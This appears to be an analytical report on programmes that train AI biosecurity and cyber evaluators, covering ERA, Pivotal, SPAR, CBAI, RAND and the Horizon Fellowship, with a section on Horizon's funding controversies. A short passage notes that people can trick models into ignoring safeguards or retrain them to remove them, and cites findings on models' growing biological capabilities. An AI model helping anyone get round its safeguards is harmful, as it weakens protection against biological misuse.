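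As at MATS, some of the fellows might have entered the field without the programme. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help to estimate the programme's effect, but with a cohort this small, the comparison could only detect a very large one.

When Braithwaite described the Hub's part-time projects in 2024, she suggested checking a few months later whether participants had moved into biosecurity. More than eight months have passed since the winter fellowship ended, but the Hub and ERA do not appear to have published such a check. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* highlights former fellows at AISI, RAND and Apollo Research, but these are selected examples from all of ERA's programmes, so they are weak evidence of the biosecurity fellowship's results.

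### Whether the fellowship continues

ERA's plans for the biosecurity fellowship are unclear. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027* (Reuben, 2026) advertised a winter round with tracks in AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety, but not biosecurity. This alone does not mean that the biosecurity fellowship has ended, because ERA advertised the same three tracks for summer 2026 while running the biosecurity fellowship as a separate programme.

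In its summer advertisement, however, ERA said that biosecurity applications would open soon. Its winter 2027 call has no such notice. The timing also makes a winter round unlikely. For the January 2026 start, ERA closed applications in early November and made offers later that month, but by early December 2026 it had apparently not announced an equivalent round for January 2027. ERA still lists AI and biosecurity among its areas of work, so it could run the fellowship again in the summer.

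Even a one-winter gap affects the supply of evaluators, because the fellowship is one of very few full-time programmes in Europe for people who want to work on both AI and biology. Someone who finishes a doctorate in the autumn may not wait until July for a place.

### Pivotal's biodefence fellowship

Pivotal already covered AIxBio in its AI safety fellowships when it launched the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship. The first round ran for nine weeks in London, from 3 August to 2 October 2026. Pivotal planned for at least 20 fellows, probably more than ERA had in either of its biosecurity cohorts. It offered a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, help with travel and accommodation, and weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager. Fellows with strong projects could get up to two more months of funding. In Pivotal's previous AI safety cohort, about 90% of the fellows who sought an extension received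 one.

Applicants did not need a background in biology. Pivotal wanted engineers, founders and people good at running things as well as researchers, because much of the work of protecting people from a pandemic is practical. It listed eight project areas: AIxBio, detection, protective equipment, medical countermeasures, policy, crisis planning, mirror life (synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and "biohardening" (making it harder for pathogens to spread through buildings).

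AIxBio was the only area in which a fellow would clearly learn to evaluate models. If 20 fellows had split evenly among the eight areas, two or three would have chosen it, and some AIxBio projects don't involve evaluation. The mentors' employers also suggest an emphasis on defence. Five of the 17 work at Blueprint Biosecurity, which specialises in physical protection, and two are from SecureBio, which does both detection and evaluation.

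Pivotal does not appear to have published any outcomes yet. Fellows who took the full extension would only have finished around the start of December.

### The argument for physical defences

Pivotal's organisers chose this emphasis because they do not think society can rely only on preventive measures such as evaluating models, adding safeguards to them and screening DNA orders. They want all three to improve, but they argue that prevention fails if an attacker succeeds even once. People can trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, or retrain it to remove them. Once a developer has released a model's weights, anyone with the right hardware can run it beyond the developer's control.

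The organisers also think attackers will benefit from AI sooner than defenders. Someone with AI help might design a new pathogen in weeks, but distributing respirators to a country's essential workers would take months, and fitting buildings with better air filtration would take years. Defences therefore have to be in place before prevention fails. The organisers expect the most dangerous period to fall within the next 3 to 15 years, before AI-driven industry can provide protection on a very large scale.

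The organisers argue that such defences can work because, although an enormous number of pathogens are possible, they can enter the body only through the lungs, mouth or skin. A good respirator blocks a virus whether or not anyone has identified it. The organisers also point out that perhaps fewer than 30 people work full-time on these defences, so twenty fellows could make a noticeable difference.

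The point about respirators is persuasive, since a defence that works without knowledge of the pathogen does not depend on forecasting what AI will be able to do. The claim that prevention must work every time is weaker. If safeguards stop nine of ten would-be attackers, the tenth may still cause a disaster, but there are 90% fewer disasters to survive. Physical defences can also fail, because people have to own the respirators, wear them properly and know when to put them on.

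Coefficient Giving, Pivotal's main potential funder in this area, has similar priorities. Abbey, who works on training and recruitment there, wrote in early 2026 that the existing programmes were mostly about AIxBio and that little was available on protective equipment, biohardening, detection and medical countermeasures. She encouraged organisations to fill the gap, partly because defensive work is harder to misuse than red teaming, which involves deliberately looking for ways to cause harm and can produce dangerous information.

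### The case for training evaluators

Pivotal's argument depends on the work of evaluators. As evidence that AI is increasing the threat, the organisers cite an Anthropic trial in which people with access to Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than people with only the internet, a measured improvement of about 2.5-fold. But Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from AI when novices tried to complete the core laboratory tasks. Both results could be right, since writing a plan is different from growing a virus. Policymakers deciding how urgently to stockpile respirators need evaluators to find out which of these abilities is improving and how fast.

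Evaluation also has to keep pace with new models. A test result from 2026 may be of little use in judging a 2028 model, whereas a respirator bought in 2026 will still work against a pathogen designed with that model. Employers have been recruiting accordingly. SecureBio tripled its AI team in 2025. *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (Tessa and Anemone, 2026) reported that SecureBio expected to advertise more AI posts soon and that Active Site planned to hire someone to lead its AI evaluations.

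The tasks are becoming more specialised too. SecureBio reported in the same newsletter that it had finished a benchmark for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. The benchmark uses unpublished biological data to test for abilities beyond those of human experts. Building it requires people who can judge whether a biological question is difficult and fair.

Abbey's warning about red teaming applies to some of this work, but it is also a reason for supervised training. Someone learning to test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses needs an experienced person to say which questions to avoid and which results to keep private, whereas a newcomer can practise designing an air filter at home without much risk. Mentored places are therefore more useful to a future evaluator than to many people in physical defence.

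The two kinds of training do not always compete for the same people. An engineer who joined Pivotal to work on ventilation would probably never have become a biological evaluator. They compete more for biologists, who could do either kind of work, and for mentors. Jacob Swett and Aman Patel, for example, offered physical-defence projects at both MATS and Pivotal. If training programmes follow Coefficient Giving's advice, the number of biosecurity fellows will probably grow faster than the number of new evaluators.

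### SPAR and the Cambridge Boston programme

People who cannot leave a job or a degree can apply to the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which is remote and part-time. SPAR added biosecurity in spring 2026, with the Hub's help. That round ran from 16 February to 16 May and offered 11 biosecurity projects out of more than 130. Participants typically work 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours over three months, compared with roughly 300 hours in ERA's eight-week fellowship.

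The top of that range is enough for a biologist who knows some Python to build and run a small evaluation, while at the bottom a participant might manage only one part of someone else's. Supervision varies too, as mentors can choose to give two to ten hours a week, according to SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026*.

SPAR did not say how many of the 11 biosecurity projects were about evaluation. It listed about 58 projects under alignment, evaluation and control, and about 21 under security, which includes cyber risks. Its category totals add up to about 166, so some projects must appear in more than one category, and a biological evaluation could appear in two. SPAR says past participants have found full-time and part-time jobs in AI safety, but it gives no figures, and most of them took part before the biosecurity projects began.

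The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) has started an AIxBio fellowship in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Program Lead, AIxBio*, CBAI sought a founding organiser to start in May 2026, who would choose the mentors, design the programme and work out how to measure what happens to fellows. It expected the organiser to be able to discuss capability evaluations with fellows and mentors. CBAI named SecureBio and Coefficient Giving as partners. It did not say how many fellows it would take.

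The location is an advantage for learning about uplift studies. SecureBio and Active Site both have laboratories in Kendall Square, near CBAI's office, so fellows might be able to see how a trial works in the laboratory. Tessa and Anemone reported that two CBAI fellows had joined Active Site by June 2026. They did not say whether the two came from the AIxBio fellowship or CBAI's older AI safety programme, or whether they were employees or on a temporary attachment. Active Site was then running laboratory studies to inform rules on DNA synthesis, so the fellows may have worked on those instead of its trials of AI assistance.

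## RAND: fellowships inside an organisation that evaluates models

RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship lasted from six months to three years, and fellows worked in the same centre as people who tested AI models for biological risks. The fellowships in Cambridge and London last about two months, after which fellows who want to keep testing models have to find a team to join. RAND now advertises mainly fixed-term staff jobs, some of which it calls residencies, and may no longer admit fellows.

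### How the fellowship worked

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. Matheny used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. The grant notice does not name the programme, but the fellowship fits the description. In 2025 Matheny put part of another gift, of $2.5 million, into a technology policy training programme, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

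The fellowship belonged to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP). An early version of the advertisement *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* said that fellows typically started with one year and could stay for two more. RAND later cut the usual first term to six months but kept the three-year limit. It accepted people from undergraduates to mid-career professionals, full-time or part-time, and let them work remotely. Fellows in the US received between $40,000 and $200,000, plus help with health insurance. They had to be eligible for a US or British security clearance.

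Fellows did their own research with a RAND policy expert as mentor. They could also spend up to one day a week, or about 26 days over a six-month fellowship, on projects for RAND's clients. Fellows were not guaranteed experience of testing models. They had to work with the evaluation team to learn evaluation, and could have spent three years on export controls instead.

### Whether RAND still takes fellows

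On 1 October 2025 RAND merged TASP with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). The fellowship continued under the new centre's name. In May 2026 an online opportunities board still listed *Fellows, Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, with the same range of fellowship lengths and stipends. An AI model wrote the board's summary of the fellowship, and the listing may have stayed up after RAND stopped taking applications.

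RAND has probably stopped or paused general recruitment to its CAST fellowship, though it does not appear to have announced a closure. In August 2026 RAND's *Site Map* still linked to the fellowship. By November RAND's *Educational Opportunities* listed summer posts for graduate students and a nuclear security fellowship, but not the CAST fellowship. CAST's page directs applicants to staff jobs and does not mention fellows. A staff post is probably the better route for someone who wants to evaluate models there.

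RAND has not published the number of fellows, and CAST's public staff list, RAND's *Staff*, names only seven leaders. The 2023 gift of $5.5 million allows a very rough estimate. At $120,000 a year, the middle of the stipend range, it would pay for about 46 years of full-time fellowship. That could mean 15 people for three years each or about 90 people for six months each. The true number could fall outside this range because RAND spent some of the gift on research and also had other donors.

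### Fixed-term jobs on the evaluation team

In 2025 RAND began advertising jobs in which people would work on evaluations from the start. The entry requirements varied widely.

| Post | Advertised | Term | Minimum entry | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST fellowship | May 2026 | Typically 6 months, up to 3 years | Undergraduate | $40,000–$200,000 |
| AI Biosecurity Evaluations Associate | May 2025 | 1 year, up to 3 | Bachelor's degree | $47,100–$156,500 |
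| Biosecurity Research Resident | November 2025 | 2 years, up to 3 | Doctorate and 3 years' experience, or a lower degree and more experience | $141,800–$267,100 |
| AI & Biosecurity Research Resident | May 2026 | 3 years, renewable | Doctorate, or a lower degree and experience | $126,400–$274,300 |

RAND's *AI Biosecurity Evaluations Associate* post was the closest to a training position. RAND asked for expertise in a relevant field or the ability to develop it quickly, and Python was optional. Associates were to help build threat models and run evaluations alongside biosecurity experts, machine-learning engineers and policy researchers. Applicants had to propose a research project in under 300 words, including the policy decisions it might inform and their main doubts about it, which tested whether they could choose a worthwhile question.

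In November 2025, RAND sought a resident to run the evaluation team's biological work, including overseeing more than five people and over $10 million in funding. Candidates needed expertise in biology and a strong interest in evaluation. Experience of evaluating AI was not required, but was one of several desirable backgrounds, along with biodefence and work at an AI company. Like AISI, RAND was therefore willing to hire a biologist who would learn some of the evaluation methods on the job.

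RAND advertised another residency on the same team for work on AI-enabled biological tools, such as models that design proteins. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had recently surveyed more than 1,100 of these tools, examined 57 in detail and rated 13 as high priorities for reducing risk. Evaluating them takes a different skill from testing a chatbot, because the evaluator has to judge what a specialised tool would add for someone who already knows how to use it.

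By May 2026 the title covered a wider range of work. RAND's *AI & Biosecurity Research Resident* posting was for several people to study AI and biosecurity risks and write for policymakers. It cited a report on DNA-order screening as an example of the centre's work and did not mention running evaluations. Counting all of RAND's biosecurity residents as evaluators would therefore overstate the number of evaluators, as it would for MATS's biosecurity track.

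Residents can also be experienced biosecurity experts before they arrive. Byron Cohen, a current RAND resident who mentors a MATS biosecurity stream, came from DARPA, had previously worked in the White House's pandemic office and has a Harvard doctorate in population health. The residency gives someone like him time to work on AI and biology.

### Learning on live evaluations

RAND's evaluation residency lasts two years, about ten times as long as MATS's programme. MATS participants have ten weeks, which is enough time for little more than a prototype. The RAND resident is responsible for every stage of an evaluation, from building the threat model and running the tests to explaining the results to officials.

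Because the term is longer, residents also see their tests go out of date. In RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), Sella Nevo, then CAST's director, said that models could do very little when RAND began evaluating them three years earlier. By July 2026, he said, they could design and make potentially concerning products without human involvement by using cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments on remote instructions. RAND's evaluations showed that models were getting closer to making pathogens on their own. Nevo also said that including agents in evaluations had revealed many previously undetected abilities.

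An evaluator who stays through such changes has to notice when a test no longer measures what matters, replace it, and explain why the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. A ten-week fellow will usually have left before any of this comes up. Working on live evaluations also teaches evaluators how confident they need to be before telling a government that a model is dangerous.

However, a team with deadlines may have little time to teach. RAND promised its fellows a mentor, whereas its advertisements for residents describe duties and management responsibilities. A beginner might get more useful feedback from a good MATS mentor than from a busy project leader. RAND has not published evidence on how quickly its associates or residents learn, so the main arguments for learning on the job are the longer terms and the range of the work.

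Much of RAND's evaluation work now takes place within Canary, a joint initiative with METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models can act autonomously. According to RAND's *Canary*, the partners develop methods for testing models before release and share the results. The Audacious Project, the initiative's main funder, states in *Canary* (2024) that the aim is to make rigorous safety evaluation possible for any new AI system by 2027. Canary gives RAND's evaluators regular contact with specialists in autonomous agents, whom a lone fellow would struggle to find. RAND does not say how many people work on Canary or how many are former fellows.

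### Cyber evaluation

RAND has offered fewer clear openings in cyber evaluation. When it advertised for associates in May 2025, its evaluation team was focusing on biological risk. CAST's AI security group assesses what the most advanced models can do in cyberattacks, but it also works on protecting AI systems from theft and sabotage. MATS's *Gabriel Kulp* describes a Technology and Security Policy fellow who was working out how to defend the most sensitive AI data centres, which takes deep knowledge of attackers but does not involve testing models.

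RAND's *Associate AI Security Resident* post, which appeared in April 2026, was the nearest cyber equivalent of the biosecurity residencies. It lasted three years and was renewable. Residents might build software for evaluating AI cyber capabilities, develop threat models for AI systems or identify where new security research was most needed, so the time they spent on evaluation could range from very little to most of the three years.

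RAND required programming skills, a record of leading complex projects, and technical experience in a field such as security or software engineering. It preferred people who had completed advanced training in offensive operations, such as the Computer Network Operations Development Program, a US government course. Experience of AI research was optional. The post would be a better fit for a government hacker who wants to learn how to test models than for a machine-learning graduate who wants to learn hacking.

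This is a small training effort for a risk that CAST's leadership considered urgent. In July 2026 Nevo called cyberattacks the most imminent danger from AI. He thought models that let an unskilled person break into an entire business network could become widely available within a year. Yet the specific capabilities he cited when asked about Canary's findings were biological. RAND may do more cyber testing than it publicises, particularly for government clients, but a newcomer can see few ways into it.

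### Jeffrey Lee and other traced careers

Jeffrey Lee is one example of a fellow who became an evaluator. He is a molecular biologist with a doctorate from Princeton, where he used computer screening and laboratory tests to look for small proteins in gut bacteria that affect how microbes interact with each other and with their host. He was later a Technology and Security Policy fellow, and RAND's profile *Jeffrey Lee* now lists him as an AI Biosecurity Evaluations Research Scientist. He mainly designs evaluations of how people could misuse highly capable models, and he serves as a biology expert at CAST.

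His case shows that a biologist could move from the fellowship to a specialist evaluation job in the same organisation. It is weaker evidence that the fellowship caused the move, because Lee might have become an evaluator anyway given his earlier work. Before joining RAND, he had studied the international governance of AI and biology on another fellowship and led the creation of a biosecurity education resource for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. The RAND fellowship could still have helped by letting him and the evaluation team try working together before either committed to a permanent job.

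RAND gives no dates for Lee's fellowship or his current post. *AI Biosecurity Evaluations Research Scientist* (2025) shows that RAND was recruiting for a job with his present title in June 2025, but he may have started before or after that. Without an end date for his fellowship, a figure for how many fellows still work in evaluation one or two years later cannot include him.

Other careers are harder to connect to evaluation. Lawfare's *Marianne Lu* identifies her as a Technology and Security Policy fellow but does not describe her research. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Arthur Goemans* describes him as a RAND research fellow about to join the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He has worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. Evaluation results often serve as evidence in a safety case, but writing one is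 a different job from running the tests. His profile does not say whether his RAND post was the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship.

Of the three people whose profiles clearly identify them as current or former Technology and Security Policy fellows (Lee, Kulp and Lu), only Lee is known to evaluate models. This is not a usable success rate, because the three are not a random sample and the other two profiles may be out of date. Searching RAND's staff pages for former fellows would miss those who left RAND, whether to test models at AISI or to work for a drug company.

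Even with a complete list, adding up the programmes' totals could count the same person more than once. RAND's Barbara Del Castello, who studies AI and biology, has been a fellow of two other biosecurity programmes, for example.

### RAND's statement about its alumni

In several job advertisements, RAND said its alumni had gone on to important roles in government, AI companies and research. The November 2025 version listed the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, the Defense Department, Congress, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the EU AI Office and AISI, as well as other think tanks and new organisations that alumni had founded. A longer version from July 2025 included Anthropic and the US AI Safety Institute, which the government had by then renamed CAISI.

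The list is plausible, and Goemans's planned move fits its category of other think tanks. But RAND did not name the alumni or say how many there were, what jobs they took or how long they stayed. Eight people, one at each named institution, would make that part of the November statement true. They would be 40% of 20 alumni but 8% of 100.

It is also unclear whom RAND counted as alumni. In May 2025 the statement followed a description of TASP, so readers would naturally take "alumni" to mean people who had worked at that centre. The November advertisement put almost the same words after a description of RAND as a whole, which is much older and has employed far more people. Neither version was limited to fellows, so a senior researcher who left RAND for the Defense Department could count as an alumnus without having been in a training programme.

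The statement about where former fellows went is reasonable evidence that experience at RAND can lead to influential jobs, but it does not establish that any of them left to test models elsewhere. Someone in Congress or at the National Security Council may use evaluation results but is unlikely to produce them. AISI and the AI companies employ evaluators, but they also hire people for policy, security and operations.

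## The Horizon Fellowship: placing technical experts in US policy jobs

The Horizon Fellowship pays people who know about AI, biotechnology or another new technology to work in US policy for up to two years, at federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks in Washington, DC. Its fellows are more likely to work for someone who reads the results of AI model tests than beside a team that runs the tests, as RAND's fellows could.

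### The first class

The programme began in 2022 as Open Philanthropy's Technology Policy Fellowship. Its first class had 15 fellows, ten in AI and five in biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to the executive branch and two to the Senate. Max Katz, for example, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. He had a doctorate in physics and had worked at the chip company Nvidia, where he helped the Department of Energy use its supercomputers.

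Horizon's founders ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and pay the fellows directly. They were trying to fix a shortage of technical experts in government. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, less than 1% of people with new AI doctorates go into government, which hires slowly and pays scientists much less than companies do. A fellowship avoids part of the problem because the host office doesn't have to pay the fellow's salary.

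### Selection, training and matching

Applicants need to know their technology, whether from a job, a degree, research or serious independent study, but they don't need policy experience. Horizon is selecting fellows for the 2027 cohort through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*. Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November 2026.

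| Level | Typical experience | First term | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no doctorate | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a doctorate | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, with leadership experience | 12 months | $190,000 or more |

Fellows can sometimes renew for a second term. They also receive $17,000 towards benefits such as health insurance, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. The middle salary is near the bottom of the range RAND offered its biosecurity residents in May 2026.

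Horizon fellows train for ten weeks, from January to March. The training is remote and part-time, so they can keep their jobs or finish their degrees. They learn how the federal government works and practise writing memos and analysing policy, then meet people from across the field during a weekend in Washington.

In April and May the fellows look for hosts. They choose which offices to approach, and Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most get several offers. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks. Once a placement starts, usually in the summer, Horizon pays the salary and the host directs the work.

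The 2026 cohort of 35 fellows was the largest so far, according to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026), a job advertisement from January. Horizon had already placed more than 80 fellows. If all 35 found hosts, it has now placed more than 115.

In July 2026 Horizon also recruited for an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices as quickly as possible to work on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists AI evaluations, cybersecurity and biosecurity among the relevant areas of expertise. Fellows earn $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and senior fellows at least $250,000. This looks like the Horizon programme most likely to put a working evaluator into a federal agency. But it is meant for people who can contribute from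 their first day, so it would mostly move existing evaluators between jobs.

The Career Accelerator is a lighter programme for people looking for their own way into AI policy. Over nine months, participants work remotely with a mentor and get help with applications, introductions to employers and optional training of up to about five hours a week in the early weeks. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* advertises grants of up to $100,000 per person, but most participants will probably receive far less. Horizon committed about $400,000 to the first two cohorts, which had over 60 participants, an average of less than $7,000 each. In January, Horizon planned to expand the programme to at least 100 to 150 participants a year.

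### Biosecurity and cyber experts among the fellows

Five fellows, a third of the first class, were biosecurity fellows, but few resembled the virologists evaluation teams advertise for. One was a physician, one a lawyer specialising in non-proliferation and one a health writer and researcher. Another had run biological and chemical threat reduction projects as a government contractor, and the fifth had a degree in biology and microbiology and then worked in global health. None of their profiles mentions laboratory research on pathogens.

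Two of the AI fellows had studied cybersecurity. Lisa Einstein had specialised in cyber policy and security during a master's degree and went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend US networks. Krystal Jackson had a master's degree in information security policy and joined a project on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University. Neither profile mentions experience of breaking into systems, which AISI asks of its cyber researchers.

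Horizon doesn't appear to have published a similar breakdown for later cohorts. If a third of all fellows so far had come from biosecurity, that would be nearly 40 people. Some would be doctors and lawyers, as in the first class, so fewer than that could write a good virology question.

It is even harder to tell how many fellows have worked for a body that tests models. The obvious federal host is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which did not exist when the first class started work. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Horizon now names the Commerce Department as a past host, but the department also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports. One Horizon fellow, a data scientist, spent his placement at the bureau studying whether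 export controls could reduce risks that combine AI and biology.

RAND has also hosted Horizon fellows, but they may not have worked with its evaluation team. Several fellows may have worked at a testing body, or none. Outsiders can't count them unless Horizon publishes each fellow's office and duties, as Open Philanthropy partly did in 2022.

### Brian O'Neil's move into policy

Brian O'Neil, a biologist, worked at several biotechnology start-ups before turning to policy. He completed Georgetown's master's degree in biological threats and emerging diseases in 2025, and a teacher there recommended the fellowship. According to Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O’Neil (’25) Enters the Policy World*, he planned to start in June at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, and then move to an executive branch placement.

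Someone with his background might have learnt to test models instead, but he wanted a career in public service and had gone to Georgetown for a "policy-minded pivot" before Horizon accepted him. Horizon probably made the move faster and better paid, but he would probably have left start-ups without it. Georgetown's profile of him does not name his federal agency and is too early to cover what he did after the fellowship.

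### What alumni do afterwards

In its call for the 2027 cohort, Horizon said that over 90% of fellowship alumni had moved into full-time policy or government jobs. It did not say when it made the count, how many alumni there were or how it had traced them.

The wording suggests that the figure counts fellows' first jobs, not how many stay in the field. A fellow who joined the State Department and left for a software company a year later could still count as having "transitioned". In January 2026 Horizon said that a large majority of alumni stay in policy and public service, which is closer to a retention claim, but it gave no percentage.

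The Horizon Institute for Public Service gave a higher figure earlier, in its call for the 2026 cohort, when it said that 100% of alumni had gone into full-time policy and public service jobs or graduate programmes. The apparent drop may only mean that Horizon stopped counting students, or that a few people left the field. The numbers are small. If there were 60 alumni, five people doing something else would bring the share down to 92%.

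Horizon also reported a 100% placement rate in January and a matching rate of nearly 100% in the 2027 call. Both rates cover the posts that fellows hold during the fellowship, while Horizon pays them, not the jobs they get afterwards. They are evidence that hosts want the fellows, at least when the hosts don't have to pay them.

Horizon's totals for all its programmes cover a much larger group. It says it has supported more than 1,000 people through events, career advice and headhunting, and that this led to "many dozens" of job moves. That group would include anyone who had one advice call, and might include fellows who also attended an event. The 90% figure applies only to people who completed the fellowship.

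Some alumni found lasting work through their placements. By October 2023 the Senate Commerce Committee had hired its Horizon fellow full-time. Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, who all felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But they were speaking to a possible funder of the programme, and Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers. Nobody seems to have compared fellows with applicants rejected in the final round. Horizon makes dozens of offers a year, so it could now learn more from this comparison than the small Cambridge programmes could.

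### Why a policy career is not an evaluation career

Horizon might not increase the number of evaluators, even if every alumnus stayed in policy for life, because its training does not cover building an agent, measuring a human baseline or working out whether a model has refused a task or failed at it. Fellows could learn these skills during a placement, but only in an office that does this work.

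Biosecurity placements can have little to do with testing AI models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Daniel Irowa-Omoregie* describes a doctor on a Horizon biosecurity fellowship at the security non-profit, where he studies how insurance, reinsurance and liability could reduce biological risks, including those from AI. This work may be valuable, but it requires no practice in testing models.

High retention in policy jobs can reduce the supply of evaluators. A machine-learning researcher who spends four years writing memos will miss several generations of models and most of the changes in how people test them. If that researcher would otherwise have joined an evaluation team, the field has lost an evaluator, and the loss grows the longer they stay in policy. This probably applies to only a minority of fellows, since few of the lawyers or health writers would otherwise have gone into testing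 models.

### What policy staff can do with evaluations

Policy staff who understand evaluations are also scarce, particularly in Congress. Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* that in October 2026 no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone to work only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran was about to hire the first. Most staff cover AI alongside other subjects and usually get their technical knowledge from committee staff, whose briefings each member's office then interprets.

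Moran has introduced a bill that would make leading AI companies report dangerous capabilities. Someone drafting such a law has to decide what companies must report, and could easily leave gaps if they had never looked closely at an evaluation. A company might truthfully report a low score without mentioning that it had given the model a small token budget or that the model had refused to answer. A drafter who knew about these problems could require companies to disclose the token budget and refusal rate along with the score.

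Policy staff also affect how many evaluators the government can employ. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, urged lawmakers to fund CAISI despite the administration's proposed cuts and to have it lead tests of advanced AI tools for biological design. A congressional aide who can explain why those tests need laboratory work and repeated runs has a better chance of defending the budget for them.

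The federal testing centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Congressional staff who want its findings will therefore have to request them and know what to ask. A Horizon fellow with a biology or security background could do this well after some reading and a few conversations with evaluators, which is much less training than running the tests requires.

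### The dispute over funding and influence

Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in government and think tanks through Horizon. Three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had proposed licences for advanced AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

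Some critics objected to the subject matter. Open Philanthropy has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into preventing AI catastrophes. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that Open Philanthropy's grantees would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the biggest AI companies from competition.

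Others saw a conflict of interest. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest, or draft laws that might benefit those funders.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, replied that the fellowship has no policy goals, doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk and doesn't steer fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even at the start. It said its OpenAI grant was to support safety work and that it received no shares in return. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Several congressional offices said their own staff supervised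 the fellows.

The financial charge looks weak after these replies. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had also publicly opposed licensing, so it was unclear whether the companies wanted the same law. The concern about subject matter is harder to dismiss, because a funder can influence policy without giving instructions, by choosing which kinds of expert to pay for. According to an August 2022 document found by Politico, the fellowship would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks. The document also included a promise of ideological diversity and no requirement for a particular worldview, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that beliefs played no part.

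Later criticism has focused on chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed to a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee who had worked in support of export controls, a policy many effective altruists favour. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill to give American customers priority for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Many national security conservatives support such controls for their own reasons, so Banks may have introduced it without the fellow's influence.

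Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors have a wide range of political views and that hosts decide what fellows do. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and found that some fellows had published essays against heavy regulation or predictions of AI catastrophe. That is decent evidence against party bias, but it doesn't show whether the programme directs attention towards some risks and away from others.

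The disclosure rules are weaker than critics would like. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay people who work temporarily in the federal government. These people must follow the federal conflict-of-interest law, which generally bars them from decisions that would affect their own or their employer's finances. A Horizon fellow's employer is Horizon, so the law does not automatically cover the interests of Horizon's donors. A Senate office must report who is paying a fellow from outside and what the fellow does, but it can name Horizon as the payer without listing Horizon's donors.

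David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where the fellows come from. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby group using a separate foundation to pay for foreign policy staff. In 2023 Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million that year.

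Horizon's later funding is harder to trace through tax records. The largest 2024 grants listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* are $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor gives money and then recommends who should receive it. The filings list the fund but not the donor. Horizon could easily answer Skaggs's objection by publishing its main donors and asking host offices to do the same for each fellow.

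The argument has since become more hostile. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes how Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials attacked effective altruism by name in September 2026. The Pentagon has hosted Horizon fellows in the past, and a fellow's funding could now count against them there, whatever they believe. The 2027 cohort will start approaching agencies in April.

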